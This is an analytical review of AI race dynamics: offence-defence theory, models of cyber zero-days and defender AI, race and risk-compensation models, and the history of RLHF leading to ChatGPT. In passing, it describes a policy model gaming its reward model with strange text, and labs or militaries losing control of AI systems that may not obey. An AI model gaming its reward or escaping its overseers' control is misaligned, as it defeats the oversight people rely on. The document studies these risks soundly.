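Europe before the First World War appears twice because its leaders misjudged the technology. They remembered Bismarck's quick, easy victories and expected future wars to go the same way, so they reacted sharply to each other's military budgets. Mistaken beliefs about the offence-defence balance can therefore start an arms race that an accurate view would have prevented.

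Jervis wrote more about whether a race starts than about whether rivals compete in quality or quantity, but one of his examples bears on the second question. Between the world wars, Britain and France expected defence to dominate again and decided that a relaxed military posture would be enough. Germany wanted to change the borders, so the same belief led it to put money and thought into getting round strong defences, and it arrived at the Blitzkrieg. Few AI companies are content with their present position, so the German case may be more relevant to them.

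### Putting a price on the balance

Jervis's question about dollars needs a usable definition of the offence-defence balance. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) proposed dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has forces worth $10 billion and an attacker would need $30 billion to beat them, the balance is 3:1, and an attacker with $24 billion will fail. If better bridging equipment then cuts the cost of the attack to $15 billion, the balance falls to 1.5:1 and the same $24 billion is more than enough, although neither side has enlarged its forces.

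The ratio depends on the attacker's goal. McNamara's cost estimates for missile defence, for example, varied with the number of people the Soviets thought they had to threaten. Anyone who describes a technology's offence-defence balance should therefore say which attack they mean.

Critics complained that the theory's supporters had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann offered their ratio as a definition and argued that critics had exaggerated the difficulty of measuring it. Their claim about measurement seems fair for two armies at a particular border, where staff officers make such estimates all the time, but it is less convincing for a whole era or for weapons that nobody has used yet.

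Weapons also tend to be useful for both attack and defence. An attacker that can build fortifications quickly can use them to hold land it has just taken. Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* examined railways, the artillery and small arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons to challenge the belief that some inventions favour attackers and others defenders. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio partly avoids the problem of classifying weapons because it compares the costs of whole forces, so nobody has to decide whether a tank is defensive. But it doesn't help with Jervis's other variable, whether states can tell offensive from defensive weapons, because a neighbouring state that sees the tank still has to guess what it is for.

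The most serious criticism is that the theory's predictions have done badly. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-defense theory*, tested statistically whether shifts in the balance affected the frequency of wars and militarised disputes across the international system, and their results cast doubt on the theory. Jervis had expected wars to be quick when offence had the advantage. Nilsson (2012), in *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, found that the wars of 1817 to 1992 did not fit the theory's expectations, and concluded that arms racing under an offensive advantage should be less severe than the theory's supporters assume. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, suggested that an offensive advantage might even discourage war, because it makes the result of a land war less certain and cautious leaders dislike that risk.

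Defenders of the theory can answer that leaders act on what they believe the offence-defence balance to be, as in 1914, and that a statistical test based on actual technology will miss this. The reply has some merit, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because almost any failed prediction can be attributed to leaders' beliefs. For AI, the theory is more useful for finding the right questions than for forecasting.

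### Ray's translation

In *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Alex Ray treats AI capabilities as offence and safety as defence. The advantage lies with whichever of the two gives organisations that favour it a strategic gain over the rest. Jervis asked whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, and Ray adapts this to ask whether outsiders can credibly see how an organisation divides its investment between capabilities and safety.

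Ray's four cases follow from this. If capability has the advantage and outsiders cannot see how an organisation divides its investment between capability and safety, the situation is doubly dangerous. Ray thinks this is the current situation. If safety has the advantage but the division is still hidden, competitors face a dilemma but may reach a stable arrangement without conflict. If capability has the advantage and the division is visible, others can spot an organisation that is putting all its effort into capability and respond, for instance by opening negotiations. If safety has the advantage and everyone can see who is investing in it, the situation is doubly stable.

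He found it hard to imagine how being safe would benefit a laboratory, as opposed to having a reputation for safety, which helps with recruiting, public support and partnerships. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that uncertainty about safety is holding back adoption. If so, a laboratory that can show its systems are safe should benefit more directly, by selling more of them, as Anthropic did once it had classifiers for Fable 5. That advantage comes from wider deployment and is little indication of whose next model will be better.

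In Jervis's argument, defensive spending offsets offensive spending, so the replies can shrink from $50 million to $25 million and then to nothing. The argument is hard to transfer to AI because a safety measure does not offset a rival's capability. If OpenAI trains a better model, Anthropic cannot cancel the effect by adding classifiers to Claude. It can train a better model too, compete on price, or accept second place. So there is no reason to expect cheap safety measures to calm the competition as cheap fortifications might calm two neighbours.

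Accidents are a further problem. An invading army harms the country it invades, but when a laboratory loses control of a model, the harm may reach its competitors and people who have never used AI. A laboratory that prevents such an accident also makes its rivals safer, which is the reverse of a security dilemma. As with other shared goods, the laboratory pays the full cost of its precautions but receives only part of the benefit, so it may take too few.

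The stakes also differ between AI companies and states. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma most strongly, and that countries able to survive a surprise attack could safely wait and see. A company that falls a few months behind may lose customers, but it usually survives. Governments that expect AI to decide wars are closer to the states Jervis had in mind.

Governments may even face a counterpart to his city defences. Two countries might have equally powerful military AI systems but use them little because neither trusts its system to obey. If one country solved the problem of control and put its system into service, the other would have good reason to be frightened, even though neither system had become more capable. It might work harder on control, deploy its own system before it was ready, or try to build a more capable one. Only the last response would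 be a qualitative race.

The comparison holds up best on visibility, and Ray says he was interested in it only as a way to clarify that question. If safety research and capability research use very similar methods, outsiders cannot tell which one a laboratory is doing. Some safety measures are easy to recognise, since anyone with an account can check whether a filter refuses a request. But a large training run looks much the same from outside whether it teaches a model to behave well or to do harder tasks, and a nervous competitor may assume the latter. Even so, Ray did not think the comparison offered much strategic insight.

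### Finding flaws before the attacker does

Offence-defence theory fits cyber security much better, because a defence there does block an attack. If a company repairs a flaw in its software, an intruder can no longer use it. Offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart, since finding a flaw takes the same skill whether one means to repair it or exploit it. Much then depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether AI changes that.

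Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more. They pointed out that definitions based on a single ratio can hide the effect of scale. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defence worth $1 million, $6 million will not necessarily beat $2 million. A wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, which is nearly useless because an attacker can walk round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that Germany's attack on France in 1940, which avoided the fortified Maginot Line, might have gone notably worse for Germany if both sides had had double the resources.

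Their cyber model concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker's effort, A, and the defender's effort, D, count how many flaws each side can expect to find. The two sides search independently, nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. As long as A and D are no larger than N, the attacker can expect to end up with

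A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. The formula multiplies the flaws the attacker finds by the share that the defender has missed. For a system with ten flaws it gives these results:

| Defender's effort | Zero-days for an attacker who makes the same effort | Effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
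| 10 | 0 | impossible |

When both sides search harder, the attacker gains at first, because with little searching they seldom find the same flaws. Once the defender is finding and repairing more than half of the flaws, further searching by both sides leaves the attacker fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also found it in a model of ground invasions, but not in one of missile attacks on a ship. If 100 missiles each meet one interceptor that works 80% of the time, 20 get through, and with 1,000 of each, 200 do. The defence never saturates, because it probably cannot fill the sky with interceptors without them getting in each other's way.

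AI tools that find flaws increase A and D together, like moving down the table. The paper predicts that this will favour defenders in the long run, provided they can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. It describes the short-run effect as ambiguous, because more searching helps attackers at first, but AI tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is no use to the attacker.

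"Effort" in the model can mean running more copies of the same AI system or using a better one. A defender stuck in the middle of the table wants to reach the bottom quickly, by either method. More copies are enough if today's system can find all the flaws given enough time. If it can't find some of them, defenders will want a better system, and protecting them becomes a reason to advance capability.

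### The arms race ratio

Attackers also study the defence and adapt to it, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out. Bono (2026) focuses on this adaptation in *The Adversarial Discount*. In his model, an attacker and a defender each choose how much AI to deploy. The attacker's AI strengthens attacks whatever the defender does. The attacker's AI also makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by finding ways to evade a detector, and this loss is greater when the defender has deployed more AI.

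The arms race ratio compares two effects: how much one more unit of attacking AI raises the chance of a break-in, and how much one more unit of defensive AI lowers it. Below 1, the defender's extra unit does more; above 1, the attacker's does. Before either side has deployed any AI, the ratio is

R₀ = α × N^ρ / (δ₀ × s × [1 + γ × (N − 1)])

- α (alpha) is how much the attacker's first bit of AI strengthens an attack.
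- N is now the number of attack surfaces, the separate places where an intruder might get in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts.
- ρ (rho) runs from 0 to 1 and shows how thinly the defender's capacity to process warnings spreads as surfaces multiply. At 1, a fixed capacity has to stretch over all of them.
- δ₀ (delta) is how effective the defender's AI is before the attacker adapts to it.
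- s is the breadth of the warning signals that the defender can use.
- γ (gamma) runs from 0 to 1 and shows how far a warning on one surface helps to detect intruders on the others.

Suppose, with invented values, that a company has ten surfaces and that α = 1, δ₀ = 1, s = 2 and ρ = 1. If warnings on one surface do nothing for the others, γ is 0 and the ratio is 10 / 2 = 5, strongly in the attacker's favour. If every warning helps on every surface, γ is 1 and the ratio is 10 / (2 × 10) = 0.5. The two sides are even when γ is about 0.44. With twenty surfaces, the ratio would be 10 without shared warnings and still 0.5 with full sharing. Bono's main result is that full sharing removes the attacker's benefit from having more surfaces to try.

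The ratio rises as the defender deploys more AI. For an attacker that has not yet adopted AI, Bono's general formula reduces to R₀ + (α + β) × d under the simple wear curve he uses in his illustrations, where d is the amount of AI the defender has deployed and β (beta) is how quickly attacking AI wears it down. In the example with full sharing and β = 1, the ratio is 0.5 + 2d, so it reaches 1 when d is 0.25 and 1.5 when d is 0.5. The defence still lowers the chance of a break-in, but it also gives the attacker more reason to invest in AI.

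That is close to McNamara's action and reaction, except that for middling rates of wear, the attacker's best reply rises at first as the defence grows and then falls, because a strong enough defence makes further attacks a poor investment. Bono also shows that, under certain conditions, the two sides settle at a single stable level of effort from any starting point. He interprets the start of the AI race in cyber security the same way. While AI was expensive for attackers, they kept to older methods until defenders had deployed enough AI to make it worth adopting. AI is now so cheap that attackers use it whatever the defenders do, so a company that holds back will not stop its attackers from using AI. This history is an interpretation, and testing it would require data on when each side adopted AI.

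Bono's preferred remedy is for organisations to share warnings, which depends more on cooperation than on a better frontier model. He expects them to share too little, because each contributor helps everyone but captures only part of the benefit, and to overspend on private defences that mainly divert attackers to other targets. He argues this part by analogy and does not derive it from his model. Shared warnings also can't stop an attacker from first breaking in through a compromised supplier, though they can help detect what the attacker does next.

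Bono's model is of little use for studying the race between AI developers, because it treats the attacker's potency, α, as set outside the model by frontier AI progress. If the next generation of AI models doubled both α and δ₀, the starting ratio would not change. Bono does not model whether defenders' demand for better tools brings that generation forward.

### Arming the defenders

Some people want to speed up technologies that favour defenders, which supporters call defensive acceleration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a mild version of this, with research priorities that cover cyber tools that favour defenders and faster repair of flaws, including those in critical infrastructure.

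The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that building AI to defend against AI threats may also accelerate offensive capabilities and shift the balance in ways that are hard to predict. For example, tools that detect software flaws can also help criminals find them. The report cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Quick defence is harder in biology than in software, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software update.

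*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the opposite case. It argues that adversaries will explore offensive AI on their own, so researchers who avoid it may leave defenders unprepared. The paper proposes confining the work to secure, well-governed research environments and using the results only to strengthen defences. This addresses the warning about leaks only if the environments are secure.

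Giving defenders a new model before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, is a way to get the benefit with less of the risk. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula shows how much a head start might help. In the system with ten flaws, suppose a new model raises a user's effort from 2 to 5. If both sides get it at once, the attacker can expect 2.5 zero-days. If only the defender has it, the attacker can expect 2 × 5 / 10 = 1. If the defender then uses the head start to reach 8 before the attacker gets the model, the attacker can still expect only 5 × 2 / 10 = 1.

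All this assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds. Bono points out that repairs are slow because companies have to keep their systems running and check that a change does not break something else. If the defender finds eight flaws and repairs only four, the attacker can expect 5 × 6 / 10 = 3 zero-days, more than if both had received the model at once and the defender had repaired all five flaws it found. A head start of a few weeks may be of little use to a hospital that updates its software twice a year.

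Giving defenders early access to a model limits its deployment for a while, but the reasoning behind it can also push capability forward. If attackers will soon have better models anyway, defenders need a better one first, and the same argument will apply to the model after that. Here the protective tool is the more capable model itself, rather than a filter or a sandbox, so a developer can sincerely regard building faster as a safety measure. The case for building faster is strongest for flaws that today's models cannot find. For the many flaws that companies already know about but have not fixed, defenders need engineers and time more than the next model.

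## Early models of AI races and the problem of risk compensation, 2016 to 2024

Several groups of researchers have built mathematical models of how a laboratory weighs its own precautions against its lead over competitors, a choice that offence-defence theory barely covers. Much of their work follows *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that the journal AI & Society published in 2016.

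### Safety as a handicap

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a competitor's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

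In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose all of them have chosen the same s, and one considers lowering it by a small amount ε (epsilon). Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win that it takes from a competitor is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, so

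s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, a capability spread of μ = 1 and hostility of e = 1, each team cuts safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If there are two teams but they are less hostile, with e = 0.5, neither cuts safety. The cuts give no team an advantage, because all n teams make the same cut and each still wins 1/n of the time. A high μ makes the race safer, because when capabilities vary widely, cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

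Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams can see each other's capability. A leader with a competitor close behind knows that taking precautions could make it lose the race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), however, cite a model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* in which making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and skimping on safety almost guarantees victory.

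The model also assumes that a disaster leaves every team with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A team that expected other people to suffer most of the damage would have less reason to be careful.

If the score measures speed, competition in Armstrong and colleagues' model raises the pace, since teams that skimp on safety finish sooner. But the model does not explicitly represent time, or the number of copies or users. Later models treat speed more directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance.

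Safety in their model is only a handicap, and they do not ask what happens when somebody invents a better safety method. To include this, suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by h points instead of one, so that the score is c − h × s. The same reasoning then gives s = μ / (h × e × n). If a discovery halves h, the two hostile teams' chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero. This result is too hopeful because capability in the model is a matter of luck, so teams cannot raise it with the resources that a better safety method frees up, whereas a real developer could use them to build a stronger system.

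### Spending the gain on performance

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) built an interactive web app of the safety-performance tradeoff model with the software group Modeling Cooperation. In the model, each company chooses a point on a curve showing the highest performance it can get at each level of safety. Higher performance brings a larger reward if nothing goes wrong, and a better chance of beating competitors, but it makes a disaster more likely.

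A safety discovery makes a system of any given performance less dangerous than before. A company can then keep performance the same and accept the lower risk, or build a more capable but riskier system. The second response is risk compensation, and the offset is the part of the safety gain lost to it.

Suppose the chance that a system causes a disaster is proportional to its performance, and a system with a performance of 100 has a 10% chance of causing one. A discovery then halves the risk at every level of performance.

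| Performance after the discovery | Chance of disaster | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | none |
| 150 | 7.5% | partial |
| 200 | 10% | full |
| 240 | 12% | more than full |

The outcome depends largely on how close companies are to what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, the level beyond which improvement is prohibitively expensive.

- Total risk falls if companies are already at the boundary, or if the discovery is large enough to take them there. If nobody could go above 120 in the example, the chance of disaster would settle at 6% or less.
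- Total risk can stay the same if companies are well below the boundary because they worry about safety. Competition may then use up the whole benefit, and small discoveries may change nothing.
- Total risk rises only if the discovery helps at all levels of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

In this model, oddly, safety research does the most good when companies are careless, because they are already at the boundary. The model leaves out capability spillover. If safety work pushed the boundary outwards, some risk compensation would return.

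Jensen and colleagues distinguish between performance that comes from investment and performance that comes from how a company chooses to use a system. With the same software, a carmaker can enable self-driving only on motorways or also in city streets. An AI company could respond to a safety discovery by training a stronger system or by giving its present one more tools and users. Both responses can offset the safety gain, but only training a stronger system raises capability. The model would count either response as higher performance, so it cannot show whether a safety discovery starts a qualitative race.

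### When safety gets harder

Jensen and colleagues look more closely at the cost of safety. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

safety: s = A × (computing power for safety)^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α (alpha) and β (beta) measure how quickly results improve with more computing power. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a heavy "safety tax". Safety, s, is expressed as odds, so s = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance, that this developer does not cause a disaster. The developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of the total performance.

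If a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and starting odds of avoiding disaster of nine to one, the odds rise to 12.7 to one (a chance of about 93%) if performance does not make safety any harder (θ = 0). If θ = 2, they fall to 6.4 to one (about 86%). The two effects cancel at θ = α/β, which is 1 here.

The paper's main result is that, when developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the world safer if θ is greater than α/β and less safe if it is smaller. Jensen and colleagues found this by solving the model by computer for many combinations of values. They regard it as a robust observation but did not prove it. They also note that there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does, so nobody can say with much confidence whether θ is above or below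 α/β for real systems.

They then asked what would happen if somebody, such as a government or a cloud provider, subsidised one developer. A very large subsidy brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because the favoured developer can be careful and still stay ahead of its competitors. This assumes the prize is fixed; a developer that profits from each improvement would keep pushing for more even without a serious competitor. A smaller subsidy can do harm if it goes to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than the other, because the less careful one may cut corners to catch up. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a short summary of the paper, Jensen suggests giving discounts to developers that pass a safety audit.

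The outcome that changes here is capability at a single moment. Cheaper computing power leads to a better system, and the parameter θ determines whether its safety keeps up.

### One laboratory without competitors

Competition tends to strengthen risk compensation, but a laboratory with no competitors may compensate too. Suppose that other people have done an amount of safety work S, and the laboratory then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is, how widely it deploys the AI, or both. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

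P = exp(−C/S)

where exp is the exponential function. When C is a tenth of S, P is about 90%, and when they are equal it is about 37%.

The laboratory values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k. C is the amount of capability or deployment, scaled so that each extra unit adds one unit of value. The constant k is the value the laboratory places on a world without its AI. A positive k means it prefers that world to a catastrophe, and a negative k means the reverse.

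The laboratory wants (C + k) × exp(−C/S) to be as large as possible. A small increase in C raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the second at a rate of 1/S. The best choice is where the two rates are equal, which gives

C = S − k

or C = 0 if S is smaller than k. The chance of survival at that choice is exp(k/S − 1). The table shows what happens when safety work doubles from S = 10 to S = 20.

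| k | C before and after | Survival before | Survival after | Survival after if C had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 15, then 25 | 22% | 29% | 47% |
| 0 | 10, then 20 | 37% | 37% | 61% |
| 5 | 5, then 15 | 61% | 47% | 78% |

Doubling S leads the laboratory to double C + k, where k is the value of a world without AI. In the top row, k is −5 and C rises by only two thirds, which offsets part of the safety gain. In the middle row, k is 0, so C doubles and the ratio of C to S, and with it the risk, stays the same. In the bottom row, k is 5. C + k has to rise from 10 to 20 while k stays fixed, so C triples, which more than offsets the safety gain.

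So the laboratory that most values a world without AI reacts most strongly to safety work, because it had been holding back the most. It still ends up safer than the others, at 47% against 29% for the laboratory that dreads a world without AI, so the result is no reason to prefer reckless developers. The cautious laboratory also gains by its own standards, because the extra value of the AI outweighs the extra risk. However, people who would suffer in a catastrophe but receive few of the benefits are worse off.

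The exact percentages depend on the formula for P, but the full offset at k = 0 is less sensitive to it. If the chance of survival is instead 1 − C²/S, the laboratory keeps that chance at two thirds however much safety work others do. Under both formulas, however, safety work helps most at high levels of C. A method that made a medium-strength system safer but did little for a stronger one would give the laboratory less reason to build the stronger one.

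Mistakes about safety can matter more than any of this. If the laboratory with k = 5 believes that S is 20 when it is 10, it chooses C = 15 and its chance of survival is 22%, instead of the 61% it would have had if it had known the true value. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, warn of this kind of false sense of security. They think it is especially likely if developers do safety work mainly for appearances, and they recommend outside audits.

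### If nobody is holding back

The derivation assumes that C can rise without limit. In practice, a laboratory runs out of chips, engineers or useful things to do with a stronger system. Suppose that C cannot exceed 5 for the laboratory with k = 5. The laboratory already reaches that limit when S is 10, so it cannot raise C further when S doubles to 20. Its chance of survival rises from 61% to 78%, and no increase in C offsets the gain.

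If C cannot exceed 8, a small increase in safety work lowers the chance of survival, but a large enough increase raises it. As S rises from 10 to 13, C rises from 5 to 8 and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 54%. C then stays at 8, so further safety work improves the laboratory's chance of survival, which returns to 61% at S = 16 and reaches 67% at S = 20. Aviation probably had a similar history. If aircraft had stayed as dangerous as the earliest ones, few people would have flown and few would have died in crashes. Once flying was common, passengers had little to gain from more reckless flying, and further safety work made each flight much safer.

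The main reply to worries about risk compensation in AI is that developers may already be going as fast as money and technology allow. If so, concern about safety isn't slowing them down, and better safety methods wouldn't speed them up. In 2024 that seemed a fair description of much of the industry. It is less accurate about releases in 2026, as Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview showed. Anthropic was holding back deployment, so one would expect compensation there. If it was not also holding back the training of its next model, the risk compensation model predicts that better safeguards would increase how much is deployed without changing capability or pace.

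### Harm to other people

The derivation assumes that the laboratory counts all the harm from a catastrophe as its own. Guest and colleagues, in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, consider a developer that would bear only part of it. For example, a system might earn its developer $10 billion and be worth $20 billion to society, including the developer's share, while a catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion and society $1,000 billion. The developer would then gain from deployment if the risk of catastrophe were below 20%, but society would gain only if it were below 2%.

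Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley" for the range of risk in which a developer will deploy a system even though society's expected loss exceeds its expected gain. If alignment work cuts the risk from 30% to 10%, the developer deploys a system it would otherwise have left unused, and society's expected loss is $80 billion. If the work cuts the risk to 1%, society gains $10 billion. The alignment work affects only deployment here, because the system already exists. The same reasoning can apply earlier, when a developer decides whether to start or continue a training run that is itself dangerous. In that case, alignment work also affects capability.

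They still consider alignment work extremely valuable and do not conclude that people should stop doing it. They recommend licences that would let a regulator block deployments, and strong security so that a reckless group cannot steal a model and deploy it. However, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models a company that builds a general-purpose system and specialists who adapt it, finds that weak safety regulation can make the final products less safe. Regulating both the builder and the specialists can avoid this.

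Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a much more sweeping argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. Similarly, they argue that if an AI system is certain to fail badly at some point, and failure is worse the more powerful the system is, then a safety measure that delays the first failure makes that failure worse. They present this as a puzzle and ask which premise readers would give up.

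This argument does not depend on anyone reacting to the safety measure. AI can become more powerful at the same pace as before, but the measure gives it more time to do so before something goes wrong. The obvious objection is that failure is not certain. Cappelen and colleagues reply that fallible people have to carry out any safety measure, and that near-perfect safety gets increasingly hard to achieve while damage stays easy to do.

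One weakness of the argument is that it considers only the first failure. An early, small disaster prevents a later, larger one only if people stop or learn from it, which they may sometimes do. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's failure to align its early Bing chatbot may have been good for the world, because it drew attention to the problem without doing much harm. But developers who fix the fault and carry on will still reach dangerous levels of capability.

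### What drivers do

The evidence on risk compensation comes mostly from driving. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an argument from before the Second World War that better brakes do not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and leave the same relative margin.

The economist Sam Peltzman applied this idea to government policy. His *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) found evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking somewhat more risks after American safety rules came in. According to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman concluded that additional deaths among people outside the car offset the lives saved inside it. Robertson pointed to several studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants.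 Those studies alone could not refute Peltzman, because he also counted deaths among people outside the car, such as pedestrians.

Later estimates of the offset were mostly smaller. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. The question stayed open, partly because of the data. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests of car safety policies had found some offsetting behaviour but relied on aggregate data, such as national figures, which make it hard to tell whether drivers became more reckless or something else changed at the same time.

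Racing drivers seem to react more strongly. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One's safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers' response was larger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance that an accident would kill the driver.

The limit on C can explain the difference between commuters and racing drivers. A commuter who drives recklessly saves a few minutes, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. AI companies are probably closer to racing drivers, at least while a small lead over competitors is worth a lot of money. That is a reason to expect a larger offset than among ordinary motorists, though one decade of one sport is weak evidence of how large. Racing drivers also risk their own lives when they go faster, whereas most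 of the people an AI disaster would harm do not work for the companies.

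## Human feedback training and safety work that adds capability, 2017 to 2026

Most models of risk compensation leave out capability spillover, where work done for safety also makes the system more capable. The most debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were worried about safety developed this training method, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT.

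### How the method works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. By then it has absorbed a lot of information but is awkward to use, because it may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes what the model tends to write, in three steps.

1. Comparisons. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them from best to worst.
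2. Reward model. A second model learns to score answers so that the scores agree with the rankings. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). With scores of 2 and 1, that is about 73%. When people's choices differ from the predictions, training moves the scores.
3. Policy training. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

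The reward model is only an imperfect copy of people's judgement, and a language model under pressure to score well may find strange text that the reward model happens to like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from where it started:

reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the model's current probability of giving the answer, p_old is its probability before policy training, and β (beta) sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an answer scores 3 and has become 20 times as likely. With β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × ln 20, or about 0.6, so the reward is about 2.4.

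This procedure does not separate safety from usefulness. People tend to like answers that are polite, correct and to the point, and the reward model learns all of these preferences together.

### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, wanted to get a basic version of alignment working so he could study where it failed. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that in the simplest plausible plans for alignment, people judge an AI's actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He expected such plans to run into trouble, partly because the consequences of actions are hard to judge. But he thought researchers would make more progress on the harder problems once the simple method existed.

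In the first paper, from 2017, people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour. An early attempt with a language model that year did not look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

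InstructGPT followed in early 2022. Its results are dated, since it improved on GPT-3, a model from 2020, but they show how much the method can add. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3.

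The models had become more useful, but it is less clear that they had become more capable. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation. OpenAI called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. RLHF mostly made what the model had already learned easier to use. OpenAI had also told its raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when ranking answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation, so one would expect the training to produce a better product.

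OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. RLHF became the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, according to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*.

### Three routes to a faster race

A safety technique can speed up the race in several ways, and the evidence for each is different.

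- The technique makes models more useful. InstructGPT is good evidence for this, although a model that people prefer may be no better at hard tasks.
- A usable product attracts money and rivals. The money pays for larger training runs, and other companies build competing systems.
- The appearance of safety makes a release acceptable to customers, governments and the press. A developer that could not have sold the model without a scandal can now sell it.

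When ChatGPT came out, Google had already announced a chatbot called LaMDA, in 2021, but had not released it widely. In February 2023 it responded by announcing Bard, which ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA. In Huntington's terms this was a quantitative reply, because Google deployed technology it already had. In April it merged its two main AI research groups, and in December it released a stronger family of models, Gemini. That looks more like a qualitative reply, though Google had been training ever larger models before ChatGPT and would surely have continued.

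In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that earlier chatbots were often offensive, and that RLHF made ChatGPT polite in a way that users, governments and the media welcomed. He expects alignment to make each more powerful system acceptable too, so companies will be able to keep building them, and the dangerous knowledge that comes with them will spread. He counts this as a reason to put less faith in alignment work, because militaries and criminals can make versions of the same systems that do not refuse.

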